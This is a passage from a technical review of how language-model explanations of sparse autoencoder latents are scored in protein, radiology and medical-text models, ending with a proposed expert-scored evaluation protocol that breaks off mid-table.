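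Short motifs scored much lower than domains in both models, which may partly reflect how the rule counts recall. A latent is credited with a domain of 200 amino acids if it fires on any one of them, but with a motif of five only if it fires on one of those five. Firing on the amino acid next to the motif counts as a false positive, even if the latent responds to the motif. The results therefore don't show that either model represents motifs less well than domains.

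Laboratory measurements offer a check that doesn't depend on the database. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* takes latents that match annotations such as "ATP binding site" and counts the positions where a mutation pushes one of them below its normal activation. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory tests. Those tests were not used to choose or train the latents, so this is good evidence that the matched latents track something relevant to the protein's function.

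Other researchers use annotations during training. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, argue that ordinary latents often mix several biological concepts, so they assign some latents to known concepts in advance and train them to fire on proteins with the right annotations. These latents should be easier to label, but a match with the same annotations is weaker evidence about the protein model, because the latents were trained to match them. Testing on proteins held back from training can show whether a latent has learned its concept, but not whether an ordinary autoencoder would have found that concept.

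### GPT-5's descriptions of 16,384 latents

In 2026, EvolutionaryScale and the research institute Biohub released an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for ESMC, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, report that a group of GPT-5 agents described every latent and sorted them into 14 categories. The two largest categories were structural motifs (3,096 latents) and sites that bind other molecules (2,984). According to Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, the latents cover protein biology from sequence patterns to three-dimensional structure.

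Hu and colleagues used the latents to predict what kind of reaction an enzyme catalyses. They trained a simple classifier on 3,894 microbial enzymes, giving it only a list of the 64 most active latents for each, and tested it on another 974. It chose the right class, out of 161, for 78.9 per cent of the test enzymes. BLAST did slightly better, at 80.5 per cent, but found no similar protein in the training set for 123 of the test enzymes. For those, the classifier's five best guesses included the right class 62.1 per cent of the time, so the latents carry some information that a search for similar sequences misses.

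These results don't test GPT-5's descriptions, because the classifier used only the latents' numerical values. Shuffling all 16,384 descriptions would not change its accuracy.

Hu and colleagues come closer to testing the descriptions when they look at which latents best distinguish each broad class of enzyme. GPT-5 had described the most informative latent for hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, as the arrangement of amino acids that carries out the reaction in many of these enzymes. The top latents for several other classes also had suitable descriptions. Random descriptions would be unlikely to fit this well, but the comparison covers only a few dozen of the most informative latents. A description could also name the right kind of enzyme but be wrong about which amino acids activate the latent.

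Swiss-Prot could provide a stricter test of the 2,984 latents that GPT-5 assigned to binding sites. For each latent, researchers could check whether the amino acids that activate it belong to a recorded site for the molecule named in its description. They would need to use proteins that GPT-5 hadn't seen when it wrote the descriptions. A biologist would also need to examine some of the failures, because some may result from gaps in the database, such as the missing entry for the Nudix protein.

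## Automated explanation in radiology and clinical text

Radiologists normally write a report on every chest X-ray, so researchers have expert descriptions of whole images, but not labels for each position like those Swiss-Prot provides for proteins. A language model can use these reports to explain latents. The most complete set of scores comes from a study of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report, the part that describes what the image shows.

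### How the MAIRA-2 study worked

MAIRA-2 can take up to three images (a front view, a side view and an earlier X-ray of the same patient), along with text such as the reason for the scan. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on MAIRA-2's middle layer. They used 158,555 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports.

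MAIRA-2 turns each image into 1,369 tokens. The researchers kept only the last token of each image, because the earlier ones reflect an incomplete image, and dropped the fixed parts of the prompt. That left about 219 tokens per case on average, of which at most three were image tokens, so the autoencoder learned mostly from text tokens. But the activations at a text token can also carry information from the images before it, so a latent might fire on the word "the" because of something in the X-ray.

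GPT-4o explained each latent from 50 examples, half from the top decile of activation and half with no activation. It then used the explanation to predict whether the latent was active on up to 200 new examples, with the active ones drawn from the strongest fifth of the latent's activations. The new examples came from different patients than the first 50, which avoids the overlap that Chen found in Delphi. However, the test did not cover the weaker four fifths of a latent's activations.

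### An explainer that could not see the X-rays

GPT-4o saw only text. Other studies had questioned its ability to read chest X-rays, so Bouzid and colleagues replaced each image with a placeholder. This was a sensible precaution, but it can make a latent impossible to explain even if its meaning would be obvious to anyone looking at the images. Take an imaginary latent that fires when the X-ray shows fluid around the left lung:

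| Text that GPT-4o sees | What the X-ray shows | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath. (image) | Fluid around the left lung | Active |
| Shortness of breath. (image) | Clear lungs | Inactive |
| Cough and fever. (image) | Fluid around the left lung | Active |
| Cough and fever. (image) | Clear lungs | Inactive |

GPT-4o can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, so it can't find the pattern. A better explainer would not raise the score, because the scorer is given the same text and would have to guess even with the correct explanation, "the X-ray shows fluid around the left lung".

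The researchers added the findings section of the report as a substitute for the image, but the number of interpretable latents did not rise. This is weak evidence that the missing image was not the main problem. Many examples already contained part of the findings, because the autoencoder's training text included them. A report may also omit details of the image, such as an earring or overexposure, and a latent that responds to either would stay unexplained.

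### High scores and low scores

GPT-4o wrote explanations for 16,299 of the latents. Of these, 288 (1.8 per cent) had a detection F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46 per cent) scored below 0.5. The table gives examples with high, middling and low scores.

| Explanation by GPT-4o | F1 |
|---|---|
| "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one side of the diaphragm sits too high) | 0.97 |
| Presence of surgical clips | 0.96 |
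| Presence of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) | 0.88 |
| Detailed comparison with prior images | 0.67 |
| Comparative analysis of current and prior findings (17 latents) | 0.50 |
| Comparison of current findings to prior studies (6 latents) | 0.40 |

Bouzid and colleagues treat an F1 score of 0.5 as chance, although a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.67 on a balanced test. The 0.67 in the table is for a latent that is active on 87 per cent of tokens, and the explanation may have helped the scorer no more than always answering "yes" would. About 8,500 explanations scored between 0.5 and 0.75, and F1 alone doesn't show how many of them were useful.

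Recall was consistently higher than precision, which the researchers take as a sign that the explanations were too general. The two explanations about comparing images fit this reading. Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an old one, so the phrase describes many negative examples as well as positive ones. It also doesn't distinguish between the 17 latents that share it.

Some of the highest-scoring explanations have the same weakness. Among the 61 latents that scored above 0.85, the researchers noticed seven apparent repetitions, including two latents for atelectasis that both scored 0.88. The autoencoder may have split one concept in two, or one latent may respond to thin bands of collapsed tissue and the other to the collapse of a whole lobe. The scores can't show which is true, because randomly chosen negatives seldom mention atelectasis of any kind.

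Explanations about things with distinctive names often scored high. The researchers listed 74 latents as candidates for further tests, most of them with very high scores, and more than 30 concerned tubes, wires, clips and other traces of treatment. GPT-4o could evidently handle the vocabulary, since an explanation about Swan-Ganz catheters, which measure pressures in the heart, scored 0.88. Such explanations may score well partly because the radiology report names these objects in words that a text-only scorer can match.

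### Four possible causes of a low score

Suppose a latent has the explanation "comparison of current and prior findings" and an F1 of 0.50. Any of the following could have happened:

| What is at fault | How it could produce the score |
|---|---|
| The latent | It fires on several unrelated things, so no short explanation fits. |
| The explainer | It fires on worsening atelectasis, but GPT-4o noticed only that the reports compare two X-rays. |
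| The scorer | It fires on reports of no change since the last scan, which GPT-4o meant by "comparison", but the scorer accepts reports of any change. |
| The missing image | It fires on something in the X-ray that the text doesn't mention. |

These causes can also occur together. GPT-4o both wrote and scored the explanations, so a gap in its knowledge of radiology could have undermined both steps. A radiologist looking at the images might recognise what the latent represents or confirm that the examples have nothing in common, but the study doesn't describe such a review.

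A training mistake may also have contributed. The researchers used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which consists of nested autoencoders of increasing size, and accidentally reversed the group sizes. They believe this slightly reduced interpretability. Bouzid and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies scored only some of their latents, so it is unclear whether 1.8 per cent is unusually low.

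### Steering as a separate check

The researchers also tested how some latents affect the report. They steered MAIRA-2 by adding ten times a latent's direction to its activations at every token while it wrote. They chose 67 latents for which steering seemed likely to work, mainly those with an F1 above 0.85, and steered each one on 7,906 cases. GPT-4o then compared the reports written with and without steering, rating changes related to the subject of the explanation (on-target) separately from all other changes (off-target).

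Steering the latent whose explanation concerned clear lungs produced only the intended change in 11.3 per cent of cases, the highest rate for any latent. Steering the latent for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) changed both the intended finding and something else in 27.4 per cent of cases. Across all the latents, about 35 per cent of cases showed no change. For three latents, whose explanations concerned rib fractures, scoliosis and notifying someone by telephone, more than half of the reports changed in unrelated ways and almost none changed as intended.

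The telephone latent had an F1 of 0.86. In one case, steering it produced a report that added no mention of a call but described a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) and fluid on the left side, neither of which was in the original.

This doesn't refute the explanation as a claim about which input activates the latent. The test's definition of success is also a problem, because GPT-4o used the explanation to decide which changes were on-target. Radiologists telephone colleagues about urgent findings, and a new pneumothorax can be one. If the latent promotes urgent findings, adding a pneumothorax was a correct effect that the test counted as an error. One report is far too little evidence to establish this, but a radiologist would probably think to check it.

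Other off-target changes may come from the method. When the original report was very short, steering often produced a longer one, and GPT-4o counted the extra detail as off-target. Steering towards fluid also can't add much to a report that already describes fluid around both lungs. Adding a random direction of the same size would show how many changes come simply from disturbing the model.

Still, latents that worked well when strengthened also tended to work well when the researchers steered in the opposite direction (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the on-target effects weren't random. Among 50 high-scoring latents, those that fired more often were somewhat easier to steer (a correlation of 0.40). Bouzid and colleagues saw no strong link between F1 and steering success, but nearly all the latents they steered had high scores, so a link would have been hard to detect.

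### Training on medical text

A model that reads only text avoids the problem of the missing image. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from entrance exams. They compared these autoencoders with Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind had trained on general text. GPT-4o mini explained up to 1,000 latents from 40 examples each, and the researchers scored each explanation on 50 more.

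One of the paper's claims is that training on a single field produces better latents. The evidence on reconstruction is fairly good, since the medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in Gemma's activations. This is unsurprising on medical text, because Gemma Scope's latents have to cover every subject.

The evidence that the medical latents are easier to interpret is weaker. The paper compares detection and fuzzing scores in a chart, without giving the averages, and lists examples from each autoencoder. Some of them are:

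| Medical autoencoder | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Frequent use of "get" | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | Articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |

The full lists have ten medical examples and nine from Gemma Scope, with an average F1 of 0.95 for each. A doctor would find a latent for mononucleosis more useful than one for "get", but F1 doesn't measure usefulness. The researchers selected the examples, so the lists don't show how common medical latents are in either autoencoder. Even the medical list includes latents for conjunctions and one labelled "Lapse Feature", which fires on text about prolapses.

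The other claim is that researchers should evaluate latents with tests specific to the field. O'Neill and colleagues object that SAEBench tests for absorption using the first letters of words, which can't show, for instance, whether a latent for pneumonia fails to fire on one type of pneumonia. The objection is reasonable, but comparing two autoencoders doesn't test it, because whether specialised training helps is a separate question from whether specialised tests are needed. A direct test would score the same explanations twice, once with general negative examples and once with medical ones, and see whether their ranking changed.

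The researchers used random passages from the medical collection as their own negatives. Few of these would be about streptococcal sore throat, which looks much like mononucleosis, so the perfect score for "infectious mononucleosis" doesn't show that the latent, or the explanation, distinguishes the two. They also excluded latents with fewer than 250 examples, which may have removed the latents for many rare diseases.

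The MAIRA-2 autoencoder was also trained on medical data, and fewer than 2 per cent of its explanations scored above 0.75. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare their scores directly, but training on one field is not enough to make most latents easy to explain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* mentions human evaluations in its abstract and steering in its discussion, but gives no results for either.

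### Labels taken from radiologists' reports

SAE-Rad writes chest X-ray reports from explanations of autoencoder latents. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 latents on a model that converts a chest X-ray into a list of 768 numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the radiologists' reports on the ten images that most activated each latent and described what they had in common. To report on a new X-ray, Claude combined the descriptions of the active latents.

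Claude saw experts' reports on the images but not the images themselves, and it saw no negative examples or weaker activations. In an example printed in the paper, Claude summarised ten reports and concluded that the latent represents an enlarged heart "in conjunction with" abnormalities of the aorta. By Claude's summary, only five of the ten reports mention both. Eight mention an enlarged heart (Claude counted seven) and two mention neither. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake, because it told Claude to join elements with "and" and to avoid "or". Both conditions are also common in older patients, so without negative examples Claude couldn't know whether finding both in five of ten reports was unusual.

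Abdulaal and colleagues tested the descriptions together by scoring the finished reports on factual agreement with the radiologist's report. SAE-Rad scored 37.2, about the same as CheXagent, another reporting model, at 36.9. Copying the report of the most similar X-ray scored 30.0, and MAIRA-2 scored 50.4. Random descriptions would very probably have scored lower than SAE-Rad's. But Claude also had access to the reason for the scan and the patient's earlier reports. In a separate test on 60 X-rays, adding this information raised the score from 32.7 to 38.5, so not all of SAE-Rad's accuracy comes from the latents.

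In this study, a radiologist in the third year of UK specialty training (ST3) corrected three reports on each of ten X-rays, 165 sentences in all, without knowing which system had written each report. The sentence totals in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Source of the report | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Edits with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 (76%) | 3 |
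| CheXagent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 8 |
| Most similar X-ray | 44 | 35 (80%) | 5 |

SAE-Rad had the fewest serious errors, but with ten X-rays and one radiologist, the difference between three and eight could easily be chance. The radiologist judged the finished reports, not the descriptions of the latents, so a wrong sentence could come from a latent that fired when it shouldn't, from a bad description, or from the way Claude combined several good ones.

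The researchers also tested two latents by picturing their effects. They trained an image generator to draw an X-ray from the 768 numbers, then raised or lowered one latent. Raising the pacemaker latent added a pacemaker to the picture, and lowering it again removed the pacemaker. A radiologist could judge such pictures much more directly than a list of altered sentences. However, the researchers had picked both latents by looking through the images that activated them most strongly.

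### Explainers that see the images

Newer medical models can process images directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two image models, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The models were BiomedParse, which is trained on medical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, described each latent from five images and details such as scan type and body part. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same five images and picked the best match from five descriptions, including the one it had written for that latent.

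MedGemma picked the real description for 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents and 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents, compared with about 20 expected by chance. It therefore wrote descriptions that fitted the images, which GPT-4o had no opportunity to do in the MAIRA-2 study. DINOv3's higher score is a reason to doubt that specialised models always have more interpretable latents.

The test was easy in several ways, however. It used the 100 latents whose strongest images agreed most on which organs were present. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen latents, so the choice might have been between a CT scan of the abdomen and an MRI scan of the head. MedGemma judged the same images it had used to write the description. The researchers had also trained autoencoders on a BiomedParse model with random weights, but left them out of this test. The scans excluded disease, so the results don't show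 whether MedGemma can describe latents for tumours or fractures.

### The missing expert reviews

None of the four studies reports results from subject experts who judged the explanations of individual latents. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation "a key next step".

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) describes a pathology method that names the tissue patterns that distinguish groups of patients. To test it, the researchers chose tasks where the relevant patterns were already known and prepared an agreed explanation for each. Checking a written explanation against an agreed one is better than relying on a model's judgement. This check works only for patterns that experts already recognise, and the paper treats new ones as hypotheses until somebody confirms them outside the model.

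Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to single-cell biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) comes with public, interactive atlases of latents from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. But published figures on how subject experts rate a model's explanations of latents are hard to find in any of these fields, though some may exist, particularly in genomics or chemistry.

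Much of the material for such a review in radiology is already available, because Bouzid and colleagues have released their autoencoder and all of GPT-4o's explanations. A radiologist who spent half an hour on each could check the 288 best-scoring explanations in 144 hours.

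## How to evaluate explanations in a specialised domain

GPT-4o had already scored those 288 explanations, so asking a radiologist to spend 144 hours on them needs a reason. The reason is that GPT-4o may not know enough radiology to write a good explanation or to notice a bad one. Put generally, the argument runs:

1. An explainer can name only patterns that it recognises.
2. A scorer applies an explanation using its own knowledge of the subject.
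3. If the explainer and the scorer are the same model, or similar models, they may lack the same knowledge.
4. A high score from such a pair therefore can't certify an explanation in a field that neither may know, however well the pair does on general text.

### How well the premises hold up

An explainer can sometimes describe a pattern without knowing what it is. One that had never heard of collagen could still write "glycine at every third position", and this would predict the latent correctly. But an explainer that lacks the relevant knowledge may miss what the positive examples share when it isn't visible on the surface, as with the base64 strings that all decoded to ordinary text. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025), which used GPT-4.1-nano as the explainer, acknowledges this risk and warns that its labels may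 be too generic or even invented.

The scorer's ability affects its answers. Puri and colleagues compared several models' judgements of whether passages expressed a concept with GPT-4o's. Of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clear examples, Llama 3.2 1B agreed on only 21 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B on 86 per cent and a compressed Llama 3.3 70B on 93 per cent. But the passages came from a general collection. GPT-4o's ratings were also the standard, so a model would be marked wrong for correctly applying a concept that GPT-4o misunderstood.

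There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and concluded that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same answer:

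$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones (1/0.21 is 4.8). Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the fixed-answer model that Chen used as a scorer. None of these studies asked models to explain latents, so they show that shared errors are common but not how often those errors distort an explanation's score.

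### Low scores for clear latents, high scores for surface patterns

A lack of domain knowledge can raise or lower an explanation's score. Suppose a latent fires on X-ray reports of fluid in the lungs caused by heart failure. Of 50 positive examples, 15 name the condition and the other 35 only describe signs of it, such as Kerley B lines (thin lines near the edge of the lung). Forty of the 50 mention an enlarged heart, which often accompanies heart failure. So do 1 of 50 random negatives and 35 of 50 hard negatives (reports on patients with heart disease but clear lungs).

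The scorer in this example can't interpret Kerley B lines, so it accepts only the 15 reports that name the condition. The radiologist correctly classifies 47 of the 50 positives and 47 of the 50 hard negatives. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a wrong explanation and the right one.

| Explanation | Model, random negatives | Model, hard negatives | Radiologist, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
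| "Mentions of an enlarged heart" | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "Fluid in the lungs from heart failure" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

With random negatives, the wrong explanation scores much higher than the right one. Hard negatives reverse the order, even with the same uninformed scorer, but the right explanation still gets a mediocre score until someone who knows the signs applies it. The numbers are invented, and current models have learned about Kerley B lines, but the same thing could happen with any sign that a model hasn't learned about.

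Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an intruder test on 141 latents from Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. Claude saw stretches of protein with the active amino acids highlighted and some Swiss-Prot annotations nearby. It found the intruder 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found it 36.3 per cent of the time, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. Claude's prompt included an instruction to start from the kind of amino acid, so its results may reflect that instruction as much as its knowledge of biology. Either way, passing the test was little evidence that Claude had recognised anything about structure or function.

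Jedryszek and Crook then had Claude describe the 17 latents. They tested each description's claims about the kind of amino acid separately from its claims about context, such as that the amino acid sits at a zinc-binding site. All the claims about kind passed, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. To test context, they compared amino acids of the same kind, for example histidines at zinc-binding sites with other histidines. Zinc often binds to histidine, so if they had used all amino acids for comparison, any histidine latent would have seemed to detect zinc-binding sites.

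They also found the opposite problem in latent 329. Claude found the intruder only 42 per cent of the time, below the pass mark of 50 per cent. Yet the histidines and cysteines that activated the latent were at recorded zinc-binding sites at least six times as often as other comparable amino acids. Discarding all latents that failed the intruder test would have removed this one.

Something similar may happen in medical text. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained autoencoders on the embeddings that a search system uses to match medical questions with passages. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, described each latent and then used the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate it. It also made these predictions from a list of the words most distinctive of the texts that activated the latent most strongly, which requires no medical knowledge to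 compile. The predictions' average correlation with the truth was 0.440 for the descriptions and 0.439 for the word lists. On five other medical collections, the two scores never differed by more than 0.021. These latents may respond mostly to vocabulary, or MedGemma may have been unable to use whatever else its descriptions contained.

### Models know more science than they did

Most of the explainers in these studies are old or small, and newer models know far more. Leading models now score above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Hu and colleagues worked with a protein autoencoder whose latents GPT-5 agents had already described. A current model might well do much better than GPT-4o did on MAIRA-2.

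Medical experts could use even MedGemma 4B's descriptions to predict when a latent would fire. Five experts read descriptions of 30 latents and rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether each latent would fire on a given passage. Their average rating gave the right answer for 27 of 30 passages, with a correlation of 0.81. The radiology studies lack this kind of expert test, and the result is encouraging. But Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 latents from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so we can't tell from this result how good the other descriptions are or whether the automated scores missed good ones. The negative passages were texts on which the latent was inactive, and they weren't chosen to resemble the positive ones. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 97 per cent.

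High exam marks also don't show that a model can handle the main difficulty of explaining a latent, which is working out which of the many properties shared by 40 passages matters. A GPQA question is easier in this respect because it states the problem and offers four answers. A model that can correctly describe Kerley B lines could still write "enlarged heart" because that was the first shared property it found. Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to agree when both were wrong. Two strong models should therefore make fewer mistakes, but each may be less likely to catch the other's.

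A direct test would give general and specialised latents to explainers of different strengths and have subject experts score their explanations. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. Besides MedGemma, Bouchacourt and Brison tried Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B as scorers on their medical latents, and correlations with the truth stayed positive. However, all three models were small, MedGemma is built on Gemma 3, and changing the scorer doesn't test the explainer.

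### Experts disagree too

If specialists can't agree about an explanation, their judgement is a poor standard for a model. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared two explanations for each of 50 patient episodes. Their kappa was 0.04 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 for practical usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness, so they hardly agreed more than they would have by chance. Their majority votes favoured the same method as the language-model judge on all three questions, but that would happen one time in eight if each majority were decided by a coin toss.

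The specialists judged which of two pieces of prose was better, which is partly a matter of taste. Predicting whether a latent fires has a right answer, which experts can check. Low agreement about the prose therefore doesn't mean that experts would disagree in their predictions. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same specialists both tasks. Bouchacourt and Brison's average of five ratings doesn't settle the question, because an average can be accurate even when the individual ratings are not.

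### When a rough label is enough

A rough description of each latent is enough for somebody searching 16,384 of them for those related to metal binding. "Binds metal, often zinc" would bring up the right candidates, which a biologist could then examine. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, short labels were enough to diagnose a mistake. The query was how to monitor newborns taking retinoids, and the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The latents labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" counted towards the acne passage, and they outweighed the one labelled "infant health", which counted towards the right passage.

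A search tests only the labels it returns, though. If the explainer had described the zinc latent as "histidine and cysteine", a search for metal binding would never find it, and the biologist wouldn't know that anything was missing. Another of the paper's examples may have this problem. A latent labelled "pandemic impact" was active on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, which doesn't mention a pandemic. The latent may respond to the effects of illness on people's lives, and if so, a search for those effects would miss it. Measuring how many latents a search misses requires starting from known concepts and counting how many of their latents it finds.

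Rough labels are riskier in some uses than in others. A researcher who uses one to look for ideas might waste an afternoon on a false lead. A hospital that used a latent labelled "heart failure" to monitor a reporting system could miss patients with the condition if the latent fired only when the report mentioned an enlarged heart.

### Extending a few judgements to thousands of latents

Experts can't read everything, so researchers have tried to get more out of each judgement. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extends a person's judgements to a whole autoencoder. It shows the person a latent's examples with scored explanations from three language models. The person labels some latents, a classifier learns from those labels and labels the rest, and the software suggests which latents the person should label next. It suggests typical latents first, then uncertain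 ones, and finally ones on which several classifiers disagree.

The labels identify whether a latent is well explained and, if not, why. The explanations may have missed a spelling pattern or a context, the latent may have no coherent pattern ("noisy"), or it may split a concept arbitrarily with another latent. In one such pair, one latent fired on words beginning with "sta" and the other on "state", and the problem was visible only when the two were side by side.

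Three interpretability researchers used the software on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. They worked for about two hours each and gave 138, 167 and 168 labels. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
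| Automated scores and fixed thresholds, no people | 0.36 |
| One researcher plus classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two researchers plus classifiers | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three researchers | 0.62 |
| One researcher's own labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |

The researchers were clearly better than the automated method at finding noisy latents. Of the latents labelled noisy in the reference set, the automated method identified only 10 per cent and passed 58 per cent as well explained, while the researchers' sessions identified 67 to 87 per cent. But the classifiers were poor at copying the researchers' judgement. The group's score of 0.62 includes none of the classifiers' labels, because at least one researcher had labelled every latent in the reference set by hand. It is therefore not evidence about the other 16,151 latents. The software had picked many of the 233 hand-labelled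 latents because they were difficult, so the classifiers may do better on ordinary ones.

The reference labels are also uncertain. One author made them after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's labels and reasons, and Kim and colleagues say the labels are not independent ground truth. They trust the results to identify the most common kind of failure but not to diagnose individual latents.

In a specialised field, the main danger would be labelling a meaningful latent "noisy", a category that covered between 43 and 46 per cent of latents in the three sessions. A researcher who didn't know radiology might well mislabel the heart-failure latent this way, because reports about thin lines and reports about swollen vessels would seem unrelated. The classifier couldn't correct the mistake, because its inputs are the automated scores, the agreement between explainers and some activation statistics. If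 the explainers don't know the concept either, an unfamiliar latent and an incoherent one look the same on all of these. One wrong label could then spread to hundreds of latents. A radiologist would have to do the labelling, reading the examples before the explanations. The one researcher who read the explanations first later reversed three judgements.

### Choosing which passages people read

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) reduces the effort spent on passages rather than on latents. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues wanted crowd workers to judge explanations over the full range of activations, with each explanation scored by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. When both quantities are standardised, this correlation is the average of their product over all inputs.

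The activations cost almost nothing to compute, but a person has to supply each concept label. If 10 of 10,000 reports fit an explanation, a random sample of 100 will usually contain none of them. The remedy, called Model-Guided Importance Sampling, has a cheap model guess where the concept is present and then picks inputs in proportion to how much they would contribute to that average. One pick in five is still purely random:

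$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{guide}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Here p is the uniform distribution. Each label gets a weight of p/q, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate. For example, a report that was 50 times more likely to be picked than under uniform sampling counts for a fiftieth as much.

One technique reduced the number of inputs by a factor of about 13, and a second, which combines several people's ratings, reduced the number of ratings per input by a factor of about three. Together they cut the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. Even the best explanations had correlations of only about 0.2. Methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to a focus on the strongest examples.

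The study covered image models and everyday objects. In a specialised field, the model that guides the sampling might not recognise the concept. Suppose it recognises 6 of 10 relevant reports but misses the 4 that describe the condition only by its signs. The weighting would still make the estimate right on average across many samples, but any single sample of 100 would probably contain none of the 4, and a correct explanation would look worse than it is. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), suggests sampling by activation alone instead. This was less efficient but still much better than random sampling, and it doesn't depend on that model recognising the concept.

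The same caution applies to combining ratings. If each person is wrong at rate η, independently of the others, then

$$\text{odds that the concept is present} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}$$

The crowd workers were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. With a prior of 5 per cent, the probability that the concept is present is only 15 per cent if two of three workers say "yes", and 66 per cent if all three do. If two experts with an error rate of 5 per cent both say "yes", the probability is 95 per cent, so a few good raters can replace many poor ones. The prior can also come from the cheap model, and in the earlier version it could be as low as 0.1 per cent. At that prior, three "yes" votes from crowd workers would raise the probability to only about 4 per cent. Using the same prior for every passage is safer for specialised concepts.

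### A protocol with experts in both roles

The protocol below combines methods from the studies described so far with steps meant to address weaknesses in those studies. No published study appears to have carried out all of it. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Collect data from the field itself. Use separate parts for writing and for scoring explanations, with no patient or protein family in both.
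2. Draw 100 latents at random from those that fire often enough to supply examples. Report how many latents this leaves out.
3. Prepare two sets of 20 scoring passages for each latent. Each set has ten positives from all levels of activation, five random passages from the field and five hard negatives. The hard negatives should share the most obvious surface pattern, as Jedryszek and Crook recommend for amino acids. For the heart-failure latent, they would mention an enlarged heart.
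4. Add 20 known concepts with reliable reference annotations. Anyone who fails on these, whether a person or a model, has a problem with the task itself. Jedryszek and Crook found such a problem when Claude scored 17 per cent on easy controls, each based on one kind of amino acid. They had limited its answers to 16 tokens, and with 512 it scored 97 per cent.
5. Have two subject experts work separately. The first explains latents 1 to 50 and the second explains the rest, from the same examples that the model receives and without seeing its explanations.
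6. Have each expert score the latents that the other explained, once with the other expert's explanation and once with the model's. They use a different set of passages each time, in random order, and don't know who wrote which explanation. An editor first puts all the explanations into the same style, since wording alone can change a score. Both experts also score the known concepts, which shows how well they agree.
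7. Have a language model score both kinds of explanation on the same passages, with shuffled explanations as a control.

At half an hour per explanation and 20 seconds per passage, each expert would need about 38 hours.

The design gives four pairings of explainer and scorer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual score depends on the skill of the explainer and the scorer as well as the quality of the latent. Comparing the pairings helps to separate these effects.

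| Explainer | Scorer | What the pairing adds |
|---|---|---|
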